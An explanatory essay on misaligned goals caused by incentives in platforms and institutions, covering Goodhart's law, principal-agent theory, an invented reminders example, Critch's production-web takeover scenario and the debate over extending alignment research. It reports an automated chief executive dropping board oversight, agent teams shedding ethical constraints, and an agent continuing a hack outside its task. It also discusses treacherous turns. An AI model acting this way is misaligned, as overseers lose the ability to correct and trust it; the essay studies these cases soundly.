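# Misaligned goals in platforms and messaging systems where incentives, not AI, cause the harm

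## Systems that pursue the wrong goal without AI

Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what the people it should serve want. The term is used mostly in AI research, where the worry is that a machine will pursue a goal slightly different from the one its builders intended, but a system without AI can also pursue the wrong goal. Messaging apps and social platforms consist largely of hand-written rules, buttons and counters, which a company adjusts according to what earns it money and what its staff are paid to achieve. When the company, its staff and even its users are rewarded for the wrong thing, the product drifts towards it and can harm people without any machine having learned to do so.

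The drift toward the wrong goal usually starts when a company chooses what to measure. The company wants its service to be good for people but cannot measure that directly, so it rewards a proxy measure instead, which is a quantity that is easy to count. On platforms the usual proxy is engagement, meaning countable use of the service, such as time spent, clicks, replies, shares and daily visits.

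Some of what increases engagement is design features, the fixed parts of a product that need no machine learning, such as a forward button, a like count, a streak (the number of consecutive days someone has used an app) or a feed that scrolls without end. In learned ranking, a machine-learning model predicts what a user will do with each post, and the platform orders the posts by that prediction instead of showing the newest first, as a chronological feed does. X, formerly Twitter, describes such a system in the notes to its published code. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. PPC Land, in *X's algorithm source code drops*, lists fifteen actions that the model predicts, including a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a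 report. The score is therefore w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅, where each p is the predicted chance of one action and each w is its weight.

### What goes wrong when a proxy earns the reward

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, an economist on its staff, whether the public's demand for money followed incomes and interest rates predictably. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now*, recalls that the relation looked quite stable, both for a narrow measure of money and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this to argue for dropping its direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone could then keep the growth of money steady. After the limits ended in 1971, banks began to compete for deposits by offering better rates, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than the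 relation predicted. The narrow measure, which the Bank had not chosen, remained predictable. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in most developed countries: the relation that failed worst was nearly always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen.

Goodhart's law comes from a joking footnote that Charles Goodhart wrote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that when a government relies on a statistical regularity to control something, the regularity will collapse. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *Improving ratings* dealt with the auditing of British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, give her wording as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

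A few years of monetary data are weak support for a law, and Goodhart found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested on a footnote. The footnote also gives no mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four. Write G for the goal and M for the measure. In the regressional form, M is G plus random noise, so choosing the cases with the highest M selects partly for luck, and the winners turn out worse than their scores. This affects every inexact measure. The extremal form appears when someone pushes M into a range where its old relation to G no longer holds. In the causal form, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link, like a teacher who raises students' marks without improving their learning. In the adversarial form, other people undermine the measure in pursuit of their own goals. In the standard example, which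 may be untrue, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill.

These failures don't require a computer. Manheim and Garrabrant expect them in any human system guided by metrics, though they think the effect is especially serious for AI because it matters more as optimization becomes more powerful.

Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975) is about management, and it focuses on the people whose behavior moves a statistic rather than on the statistic itself, which was Goodhart's interest. The *Academy of Management Executive* reprinted an updated version as a classic twenty years later. The paper starts from the claim that nearly all organisms find out what is rewarded and then do it, or at least pretend to, and mostly stop doing what isn't rewarded. An employer who hopes for B but pays for A will get A, and is to blame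 for the result.

*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that much of the accounting research after Kerr wrongly reduced the reward system to bonus plans, as though an employer could get B just by finding a way to measure it and paying for it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proved that paying no bonus is sometimes best in a version of the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interest when you cannot see or reward everything they do. Earlier models mostly gave the worker a single task, so pay could only change how hard the worker tried. With two tasks, pay also affects how the worker divides attention between them. Their running example was a dispute of the time over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity,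 creative thinking and good writing.

The proof considers a homeowner who hires a contractor. The contractor divides attention between t₁, care and helpful advice, which the homeowner cannot measure, and t₂, finishing on time, which the homeowner can. The job is worth B(t₁, t₂), and B(0, t₂) = 0, so work done without any care is worthless even if it is finished on time. The homeowner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α on measured performance. The contractor's cost depends only on the total t₁ + t₂, and the contractor will work up to some total T without a bonus.

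If α is above zero, care takes effort that could earn a bonus, so the contractor sets t₁ = 0 and the job is worth nothing. If α is zero, the contractor does not mind how the time is split, puts in T, and divides it as the homeowner asks, so the job is worth something. A negative α, which penalizes punctuality, is also worse than zero. The best contract of this type is therefore a flat fee, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

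The result assumes that the tasks compete for the same attention and that people will do some work without being pushed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations imply a larger bonus when teaching the basics makes it easier to teach the rest. As evidence for their theory, they cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ salespeople directly instead of using independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This hiring pattern fits the theory but does not directly test how a bonus affects effort. They also describe how an employer can address the problem without changing pay, either by restricting the activities that compete for attention or by giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

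### A worked example

In an invented example, a messaging company pays a product team for message opens, and the team controls only n, the number of reminders the app sends each user per day. Opens are 10n − n², because reminders bring people back but each additional one works less well. The benefit to the user is 6n − n².

| Reminders a day (n) | Opens | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
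| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 |

Opens and benefit both rise up to three reminders, so over that range opens would look like a good guide to benefit. The fourth reminder adds three opens but removes one unit of benefit, and the fifth adds one open but removes three units. The team continues to n = 5, where the slope of the opens curve, 10 − 2n, reaches zero and opens peak at 25. By then benefit has fallen to 5 from its peak of 9 at n = 3. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an extremal failure. The team learned how opens relate to benefit from a range in which both rose, and the bonus then led it to go beyond that range.

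The two formulas differ by 4n. One interpretation is that each open is worth one unit to the user and each reminder takes away four units by interrupting them, a loss that doesn't reduce the team's bonus. Deducting 4 per reminder from the team's reward would change it to 10n − n² − 4n, or 6n − n², which is highest at three reminders, so the team would choose to stop there. A cap of three would also work. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, so would a flat salary with an instruction to look after the user, provided the team has some idea of what benefits the user.

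This example involves no trained model. The app has a timer, and the company has a counter. The optimizing could happen in a weekly meeting where people look at a chart and agree to try one more reminder, without any of them wishing the users ill. Because the numbers are made up, the example shows that this kind of harm is possible without machine learning, but not how common it is.

### Whose goal counts

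Whether the reminder system is misaligned depends on whose goals it was supposed to serve. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. Korinek and Balwit wrote about AI systems, but neither definition requires a system to learn, and they also describe businesses and governments as agents with goals.

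One of their examples concerns a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network. Mark finds out that the model has sharply increased political polarization and does not change course. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of social alignment, since the system did its job and other people bore the cost. Later they tell the story again with a Mark who is dismayed by the discovery, and now it is a failure of direct alignment, because Mark had set a goal narrower than what he wanted. The software is the same in both tellings. (Both also take it as given that such a model polarizes people, which is a factual matter and a disputed one.)

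The reminders divide in the same way. If the owner earns money from advertising and wanted opens, five reminders a day serve the owner's goal, and the system is directly aligned. If the owner wanted contented users and used opens to measure contentment, direct alignment failed at the step that Korinek and Balwit call determining the goal, before anyone had to convey the goal or carry it out. Within the company, the owner may also want contented users while the team wants its bonus. Economists have studied this kind of conflict for decades. They usually take the worker's goals as given and look for incentives that will change the worker's actions, whereas a builder of AI tries to put the right goals into the machine from the start. Korinek and Balwit think the two problems are more alike than they look, because managers also try to instil goals in their staff, and programmers often have to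 work around a system they cannot rebuild.

A platform that earns what its owner wants is aligned in the direct sense, and better engineering in the owner's service would only make it better at earning it. The complaint against it has to be a social one, based on what society wants, which Korinek and Balwit acknowledge is hard to define. Condorcet observed in 1785 that majority votes over three options can go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method of combining people's preferences avoids such problems except dictatorship. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, which ranks only the choices whose ranking people agree on. A system is socially misaligned when it goes against those rankings.

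In the reminder example, suppose that each open is worth p to the company, in the same units as the user's benefit. The combined value of n reminders is then 6n − n² + p(10n − n²), which peaks at n = (3 + 5p)/(1 + p). If the company's income counts for nothing, p is 0 and the best number is three. If an open is worth as much to the company as one unit of benefit is to the user, p is 1 and the best number is four. Reasonable people could disagree about whether three or four is right, but it is much easier to agree that five is too many. The fifth reminder adds one open and reduces the user's benefit by three units, so only someone who puts p above 3 can defend it.

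Korinek and Balwit's definition of an externality requires that the affected person did not agree, so an owner might argue, with some force, that the reminders don't qualify because users chose the app and could turn the reminders off. But Korinek and Balwit also count as externalities cases where a system manipulates consumers into buying on false pretexts, or promises social contact and delivers echo chambers. The owner's defence therefore depends on whether users agreed, and continued use is weak evidence of agreement if the product itself has shaped the habit.

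For failures of direct alignment, Korinek and Balwit recommend more robust ways of setting and implementing goals. For failures of social alignment, they recommend governance through social norms, prohibitions, mandates, taxes and subsidies. The charge of 4 per reminder would be such a tax if a government levied it. The company could also levy it on its own team as good management, but an owner who wanted the opens would have no reason to do so.

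### How much of the harm is due to machine learning

Most large platforms combine hand-built features with learned models, so a harm on one of them need not come from the models. In *Automated Trouble*, Saurwein and Spencer-Smith (2021) gathered press reports and academic papers from 2018 and 2019 about harms on Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter, and sorted them by the part that algorithms played. Algorithms made errors, served as tools for manipulators, reinforced existing harms, enabled practices such as discriminatory advertising, or added to the platform's power. More broadly, they found that the harms arose from algorithms in combination with platform design, commercial interests and social practices. Because they had searched for "social media algorithms", they were unlikely to find harms that involved no algorithm, and sorting the cases by role could not show which harms would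 have happened without the algorithms.

Machine learning can be absent from a harm, present but not needed for it, or central to it. It is absent from the reminders example, and when someone uses WhatsApp's forward button to pass on a rumour.

Software can go wrong in this way without needing machine learning. In a case from Saurwein and Spencer-Smith's collection, members of Reconquista Germanica, a far-right German group, posted the same hashtags at the same time so that Twitter would list them among its top trends. Whatever method Twitter used to pick trends, a simple count of hashtags would have been open to the same trick. Endless scroll and like counts may also belong here, even on a feed ranked by a model.

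Machine learning is central to some content moderation errors. Platforms train classifiers to recognize nudity, and these have removed works of art because they detect bare skin but cannot distinguish art from pornography. Removing the classifier would prevent that error, but the platform would still have to deal with pornography.

Researchers can test whether a harm depends on AI by removing the learned part of the system and measuring the harm again. On a social network, this means replacing learned ranking with a chronological feed while keeping the buttons, the business and the users the same. Removing the model will often reduce the harm without eliminating it. If the harm falls from 10 to 8, four-fifths of it did not need the model.

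The test can mislead in either direction. People who have spent years writing posts to suit a ranking system do not change their habits on the day it stops, so a short trial may lead researchers to blame the design for harm that the ranking caused earlier. Replacing the model can also introduce new faults, since a chronological feed favors whoever posts most often. And a company that still makes its money from engagement may replace the model with a hand-written rule, such as sorting posts by the number of replies. If the harm persists under that rule, it did not depend on machine learning, but it may well have depended on the incentive.

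People who accept this still disagree about who should deal with such systems. Some think alignment research should cover them, because a proxy can go wrong in the same way whether a neural network or a product team is pursuing it. Others think alignment research should keep to AI, where the system itself learns what to pursue and may act in ways its makers cannot foresee. Still others would leave these harms to law and product design, because a regulator can tax reminders, and a designer can cap them, without any theory of alignment.

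## The case for extending alignment research to institutions and platforms

Advocates of widening alignment research point out that a system can harm people even when every part of it does what its owner wants. If the messaging company in the worked example replaced the team that sent five reminders a day, a new team with the same bonus and the same chart would probably settle on five again. Obedient software would do no better, because the company would give it the same target. Advocates therefore want researchers to study the incentives and targets that keep producing this result, as well as the people and programs that carry it out.

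### Processes that outlast their participants

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021) called such arrangements "robust agent-agnostic processes". He was writing about human extinction in a "multipolar" world, one with several AI-equipped powers instead of a single dominant one. Such a process continues when someone disturbs one of its participants, and it matters little which participant performs which step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group also still arrives when different people lead at different moments.

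The example also shows that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person not to go to the restaurant. Critch suspects that some dangerous processes involving AI are similar. Aligning or shutting down a single AI system or company would not stop them, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate.

Such a process usually persists because of a control loop, a mechanism that pushes things back on course after a disturbance. In an economy, competition can be that loop. Companies that produce faster grow and slower ones shrink, so production speeds up whichever company is ahead. On a platform, the loop might run through advertising, since an app that sends fewer reminders is opened less and sells fewer ads, and a rival that is opened more can outspend it. Critch does not treat the process as an agent with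 its own wishes, and does not think all such processes are bad. Critch supports Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal to use market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI, as a process that could protect people.

Critch complains that too few technical researchers who worry about extinction study these processes. Social scientists do, and so do computer scientists who train many AI agents in a shared environment, but in 2021 these groups hardly overlapped with the people working on catastrophic risk.

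### The production web

In Critch's main illustration, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost their whole job, including settling quarrels among staff. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

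The most automated companies then find that they can do business fastest with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with new robotic manufacturers, form a network that can run without outside input, which Critch calls the production web. One member builds an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous payouts. Each company now roughly maximizes production in its own sector, but its real objective is a large, opaque network of parameters tuned in the early days to give good business results.

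Companies supply people with large quantities of cheap goods. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. A lawsuit would fail because the test in antitrust law is whether consumers are better off, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so nobody can switch them off. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

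Critch retells the story with the steps in a different order, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax theirs. In a much faster version, trading programs that run on digital contracts control much of the economy within a year or so.

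One can blame this ending on many agents who each contributed a little, or on competitive pressure that gradually pushed people out. Critch regards the two explanations as compatible, in the way that chemistry and biology both describe the body, and wants to act on both. That would mean giving every agent a strong preference for keeping people alive and in charge, to address the first, and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and building more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other, to address the second.

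The retellings make the idea vivid but are weak evidence for it, since Critch chose the ending each time. One reader, who had made all their mentees study the post, still objected that it assumes companies always adopt the most efficient practice. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. Another reader thought the biggest dangers do come from agents and the post distracts from them. The story has nonetheless lasted, and the worry that people could lose control this way, without any AI system seizing it, is now called gradual disempowerment.

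### What would an aligned chief executive do?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the story in the comments under Critch's post. He asked why a company would end up maximizing production if the software running it were aligned with the shareholders. He argued that competition explains why companies produce and reinvest a lot, but not why the proceeds never reach the owners. A company with aligned software would automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as any rival, and its owners would still decide what to do with the wealth. If food and oxygen ran short, its chief executive would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to secure electricity. It would also tell the board what was happening and try to reach an agreement with other companies. The software in the story does none of this, so Christiano concluded that it is misaligned in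 the ordinary sense.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that a small shortfall matters when it repeats. 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. Critch described how an automated chief executive might drift. At first it meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip them. It warns that its decisions will then match those wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle.

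An invented example with two companies shows the structure of the argument. Each board either keeps the meetings or drops them. Each cell lists the benefit to the first company's owners, then the benefit to the second's.

| | Second company keeps meetings | Second company drops them |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps meetings | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First company drops them | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company's owners gain one unit by dropping the meetings, whatever the other company does. A chief executive who serves the owners faithfully and takes the rival's choice as given will therefore recommend dropping them. Both companies end up with 2 when they could have had 3, even though no one in the example has the wrong goal.

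Christiano agreed that an aligned system need not be good at bargaining, but did not accept that Critch's chief executive was aligned. He called it "a paradigm example of being misaligned" to keep a board happy from day to day while drifting away from what it really wants. Another commenter asked why nearly aligned chief executives would not propose the missing bargain themselves. In the table, each has a good reason to look for a binding deal that moves both companies from 2 to 3.

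Much of the exchange concerned whether competition stops companies from serving people. Critch thought that entities with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to beat those that also spend on human purposes. Christiano thought the disadvantage was tiny. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and one owner saves 95 percent, that owner's share of the world will have fallen by about half when the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller in the simplest growth model, where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. The owner's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and the share falls by less than a third.

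The same formula shows that Christiano's argument depends on how much people save. Someone who saves only 25 percent, which Christiano gave as the global rate at the time, becomes 10,000^0.25 = 10 times richer while rivals who save everything become 10,000 times richer, so the low saver's share falls to a thousandth of what it was. Christiano answered that keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of a fast-growing income, and that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

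Critch accepted that supporting people costs little in the long run but worried about the early stages. He described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture that cares only about efficient business emerges and makes that culture richer and more threatening, so the other develops a similar subculture to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm a regulator, and the two subcultures cooperate easily because they want the same simple thing. Christiano asked for a concrete case, questioning why American widget makers would share their methods with Chinese ones when a company that gave its methods away would lose money. Critch did not give a concrete case in that exchange, but planned a new post to clear up the confusions.

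Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with Christiano and added an argument about governments. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. States of that size regulate companies for much smaller reasons than extinction, and honest advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch nevertheless saw at least a 10 percent chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, compared with a chance of about 3 percent or less that a single system takes over the world.

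Christiano and Critch both kept their main positions. Christiano still held that the risk comes mostly from systems that fail to serve the people who use them, and that working on this directly is the easiest way to reduce it. Christiano thought that few people were working on it and that companies might settle for software that merely looked good to a board. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on making their systems do what the companies want, so Critch thought an additional researcher would do more good working on bargaining and governance. But Critch did not want Christiano or other alignment researchers to change jobs, and called the two kinds of work complementary.

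Christiano made the stronger argument about extinction, because Critch never showed how owners who would die could keep losing control of machines that served them. The objection is much weaker against a harmful platform, because its shareholders can collect dividends while its users bear the harm. A perfectly loyal chief executive therefore has no reason to change the platform. A commenter in the same discussion added that a high share price is not the same as shareholders' welfare. Someone can hold stock in a company that poisons their own town or traps them as a customer. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, these are failures of social alignment.

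### Evidence from teams of AI agents

When Critch wrote, the claim that well-behaved parts can make a badly behaved whole rested mainly on stories and analogies with economics, but researchers can now test a version of it with AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic and collaborators, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Some teams acted as a consultancy proposing business solutions, and others as a software group building products. The teams were better than single agents at achieving the business goals but worse at following the ethical principles that the underlying models had been trained on. Transcripts suggested two reasons. Agents given a narrow piece of the job tended to drop ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those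 that did not.

This resembles a company in which each department meets its own target and nobody is responsible for the customer. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reviews this study and several others on groups of agents and concludes that alignment does not carry over from parts to wholes. Großmann also concedes that the studies define alignment differently and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The agents in this study were imperfect to begin with, so a supporter of Christiano could read the result as a sign that the single agents needed more work.

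Großmann also describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues that counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion. Pressure to conform could drive a whole population of such agents to the opposite opinion. Großmann also quotes an agent that took part in OpenAI's accidental hacking of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in 2026. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Human employees have used the same excuse, but none of these experiments involved a human company, so they provide only an analogy in support of extending alignment research to human institutions.

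### Full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a research program. In computing, a "stack" is a set of software layers built on top of each other. Here the layers are people, the software they use, the companies that own the software, and the markets and governments above those. Full-stack alignment means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value, at the same time. The program starts from the claim that direct alignment is not enough when an operator's goals conflict with other people's.

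The central claim of full-stack alignment is that incentives at one level distort values at another. Someone joins a social network because they want meaningful connection. The recommender system measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what the person wanted, so everyone higher up can do their job well and still fail that person. In *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group behind the program, extends the example to the regulator, who sees only takedown requests and compliance reports. Its other examples don't depend on AI. Schools reduce a love of learning to test scores, hospitals reduce well-being to billable procedures, and employers reduce pride in good work to performance indicators.

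The distortion is hard to undo for two further reasons. First, a collective goal can drop out of public discussion. Once politicians are arguing about how to raise test scores, parents and voters have little chance to ask for schools that develop creative or well-rounded citizens. Second, correction is slow because elections and regulation take years, while products change much faster.

Edelman and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the way engineers and economists represent values. They often record preferences, such as which of two options someone chooses. But the record doesn't distinguish a choice based on a considered value from one caused by social pressure or addiction, so an hour of scrolling counts as something the user wanted. Preferences also leave out reasons. They can show that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below, but not what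 either group would say to persuade the other. A newer method is to write values down in plain language, as AI companies do when they instruct a model to be helpful. But if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, that instruction doesn't specify whether the model should give them, refuse, or explain the ideas without solving the problems.

They instead propose thick models of value, which represent a value together with some account of what makes it a value. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without determining what they talk about. A model can be thick in several ways. It can include only considerations that are part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth merely as a means. It can require that a norm come from a community's actual practice. It can test whether a value remains useful from many people's points of view, as honesty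 does. Or it can assess whether a new value improves on an old one by correcting an error or resolving a conflict.

The most developed example comes from Klingefjord and colleagues, who used a language model to interview people about how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, such as one about a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a good answer, which moved them away from slogans. Someone who first wanted the model to cite the Bible against abortion might end up caring that the girl could consult a trusted mentor. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another in a given situation makes a person wiser, and the researchers combined those judgments into a network they call a moral graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their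 own value did not win.

That result is encouraging about asking people what they value, but it does not show that a company would act on the answers. The experiment also concerned a chatbot's replies, not the management of a platform. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations.

They ask researchers to build five kinds of thing:

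- assistants that help people act on values they would endorse on reflection, and that do not manipulate them
- agents that understand social norms well enough to apply them sensibly, so that a moderator does not ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur
- negotiating agents that make commitments others can trust
- economic mechanisms that reward companies for improving people's lives
- democratic institutions that can respond as fast as AI systems act

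The economic proposal comes closest to the problem of platforms. An AI intermediary would bargain for thousands of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they had helped. A gym, for instance, would earn money from its members' lasting vitality instead of from membership fees. A messaging app paid this way would have no reason to send a fourth reminder. But somebody would have to measure vitality, and companies would then compete to raise the measurement. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the open questions, along with how consumers and suppliers should share risk when benefits take years to appear. An intermediary that could measure only part of what helps people would face the same problem as Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner.

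### Objectives, information and principals

Full-stack alignment is mainly a plan for building things. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, offers a way of diagnosing what has gone wrong. LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem and asks when it arises between people, the principals, and an AI system that acts for them. It can arise when the system's objective differs from what the principals really want, or when the two sides do not have the same information. Since different people want different things, the diagnosis has three axes:

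- **Objectives.** How well does the system's formal goal capture the real one?
- **Information.** Can people observe, understand and check what the system does?
- **Principals.** Whose interests count? LaCroix separates shareholders, here meaning anyone who builds, sells, regulates or uses a system, from stakeholders, meaning anyone it affects.

Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests, which depend heavily on where the police have already been. The software sends more officers to those areas, they make more arrests, and the new arrests seem to confirm the prediction. This is a failure of objectives, and problems on the other two axes make it worse, because residents cannot inspect the software or demand a correction.

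The reminder system fits the same scheme. The company rewards opens rather than benefit to users (objectives), it cannot observe that benefit directly (information), and its owner may be content with five reminders a day when users would be best off with three (principals).

LaCroix's definition covers only people who delegate to an AI system, so it leaves out a team of human product managers. But LaCroix presents AI alignment as a special case of a more general problem among agents with different goals and information. LaCroix also distinguishes human agents, who bring their own values, from AI systems, which have only the objective their developers programmed. That distinction is too sharp for modern systems because, as Großmann notes, a trained model can competently pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. If anything, this makes a model harder to compare with a product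 team, whose motives are usually easy to guess.

LaCroix also expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had a precise goal and few people with a direct stake in it. A general-purpose system has neither advantage. By the same reasoning, neither does a social network with users in many countries, even if it uses no machine learning. LaCroix concludes that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, and that institutions have to manage it continually by asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

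LaCroix has in mind institutions such as safety review boards, regulators and liability rules for objectives; audits and incident reports for information; and public consultation and democratic oversight for principals. Most of these already exist in other industries. The three axes help explain how an institution can fail on one without failing on the others, for example when a regulator sets a sensible goal but has no access to the data. But LaCroix also argues that for sufficiently complex goals, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. If that is right, researchers working on institutional alignment would have trouble telling whether their methods worked.

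### Three claims that need separate evidence

Supporters of extending alignment research to institutions and platforms often move between three claims: that AI systems and institutions go wrong in the same way, that the same solutions work for both, and that AI alignment will fail unless institutions are aligned too. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

The best-supported claim is that misalignment in institutions and in AI systems shares a form. Kerr's managers, Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractors and an AI system trained on a poor proxy all show what happens when someone rewards a measure instead of a goal, and LaCroix's axes apply to each of them. But a shared form does not determine who should study these problems. Epidemics and rumours can follow similar equations, but that does not make doctors the right people to deal with rumours.

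There is less support for shared solutions, and much of it comes from applying ideas about institutions to AI, not the reverse. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) uses ideas from economics to design the inside of an AI system. It argues that a property right does not make anyone less greedy but makes theft a worse option than trade. Similarly, designers could arrange the competition between a system's internal modules so that aligned behavior is each module's best option. Even if this works, the case for extending alignment research to platforms still needs a method from AI research that improves a company or a market. Thick models of value are a candidate, but so far the strongest evidence for them comes from people's opinions about a chatbot.

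The claim that AI alignment depends on aligning institutions would matter most if true, because it would give even researchers who care only about AI a reason to work on institutions. *Assuming misaligned AI is a risk, is technical AI alignment enough*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for it from its author's experience. The author had helped coordinate the major organizations working on synthetic media to limit the harm from deepfakes. This worked for a few years, until newcomers such as EleutherAI and Stability AI released capabilities that the others had held back. The author doubts that coordination on AI safety can last unless the deeper incentives of profit, power and attention change, and therefore thinks "societal alignment" is probably necessary for putting technical alignment into practice.

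The deepfake case is weak evidence because it is only one example, and it may not apply to AI alignment. A company that withholds a capability loses customers, but it would pay for a system that reliably does what it wants. The case is therefore better evidence about safety measures that reduce profit than about alignment with the company's own wishes. Edelman and colleagues argue that good results depend on institutions in a different way, because alignment methods can succeed and still produce bad results when the companies using them have bad goals. This is harder to dispute, but it concerns what happens once AI systems already do what companies want, so it gives no reason to expect the technical work to fail.

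Even someone who accepts dependence may prefer to leave institutions to other people. Großmann agrees that aligning individual systems will not make society safe, but expects little from extending the concept of alignment to groups. Once researchers have aligned a group of agents, the same problem returns when the group deals with customers, governments and changing incentives, and they have to start again at that level. Großmann would rather put resources into making institutions resilient now than have society wait for an alignment solution that may never come.

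## The case for keeping alignment research to AI

Other researchers share Großmann's preference for leaving institutions to people outside alignment research, but their reason is that they think AI systems are unusual enough to need their own field. The LessWrong forum post *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non AI agents* challenged that view. It proposed that the field study the alignment of systems in general, arguing that the main danger comes from a system being superhuman rather than from its goals. If so, it hardly matters whether the power belongs to a machine, a business, a government or a human mind uploaded to a computer.

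The main reply granted that alignment is a natural and important problem for people who build institutions, but its writer was not convinced that the worries about AI, or the methods for dealing with them, carry over. Much of the difficulty of aligning AI comes from how people build it, and much of the hope comes from techniques that seem specific to AI. Institutions also tend to be weak when they go against interests that their members share. A platform company is a good test of these claims because it controls its product almost completely but has much less control over its users.

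### Building a system by search

The reply particularly blamed "searching for policies that behave well empirically". A policy here is a rule for choosing actions. Developers of modern AI systems arrive at this rule by adjusting a vast number of internal settings a little at a time and keeping the changes that improve behavior in training, rather than writing it themselves. A system can do well in training because it pursues the intended goal, or because it pursues something else that happened to go along with good scores. The developers may not find out which until circumstances change.

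Companies also search for what works. The team in the reminder example tried different numbers and kept the one that produced the most opens, but the result was just a timer set to five. The timer does the same thing whether or not an auditor is present, and anyone who reads the code can predict what it will do. The team chose a bad target, as an AI developer might, but it never had to wonder whether the timer had picked up some other goal. That concern arises only if the company hands the decision to a learned model, which makes it a concern about AI.

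Employees, unlike timers, can behave better when someone is watching. One commenter on the post took "power corrupts" to mean that people often make a "treacherous turn", the alignment term for cooperating while weak and betraying others once strong. Another suspected that the adage mostly describes people who fight their way to the top, and wondered how people behave when they get power without fighting for it. Neither commenter had data to support this. A company with this problem can change whom it promotes, but it can't adjust a manager's motives the way a developer adjusts a model.

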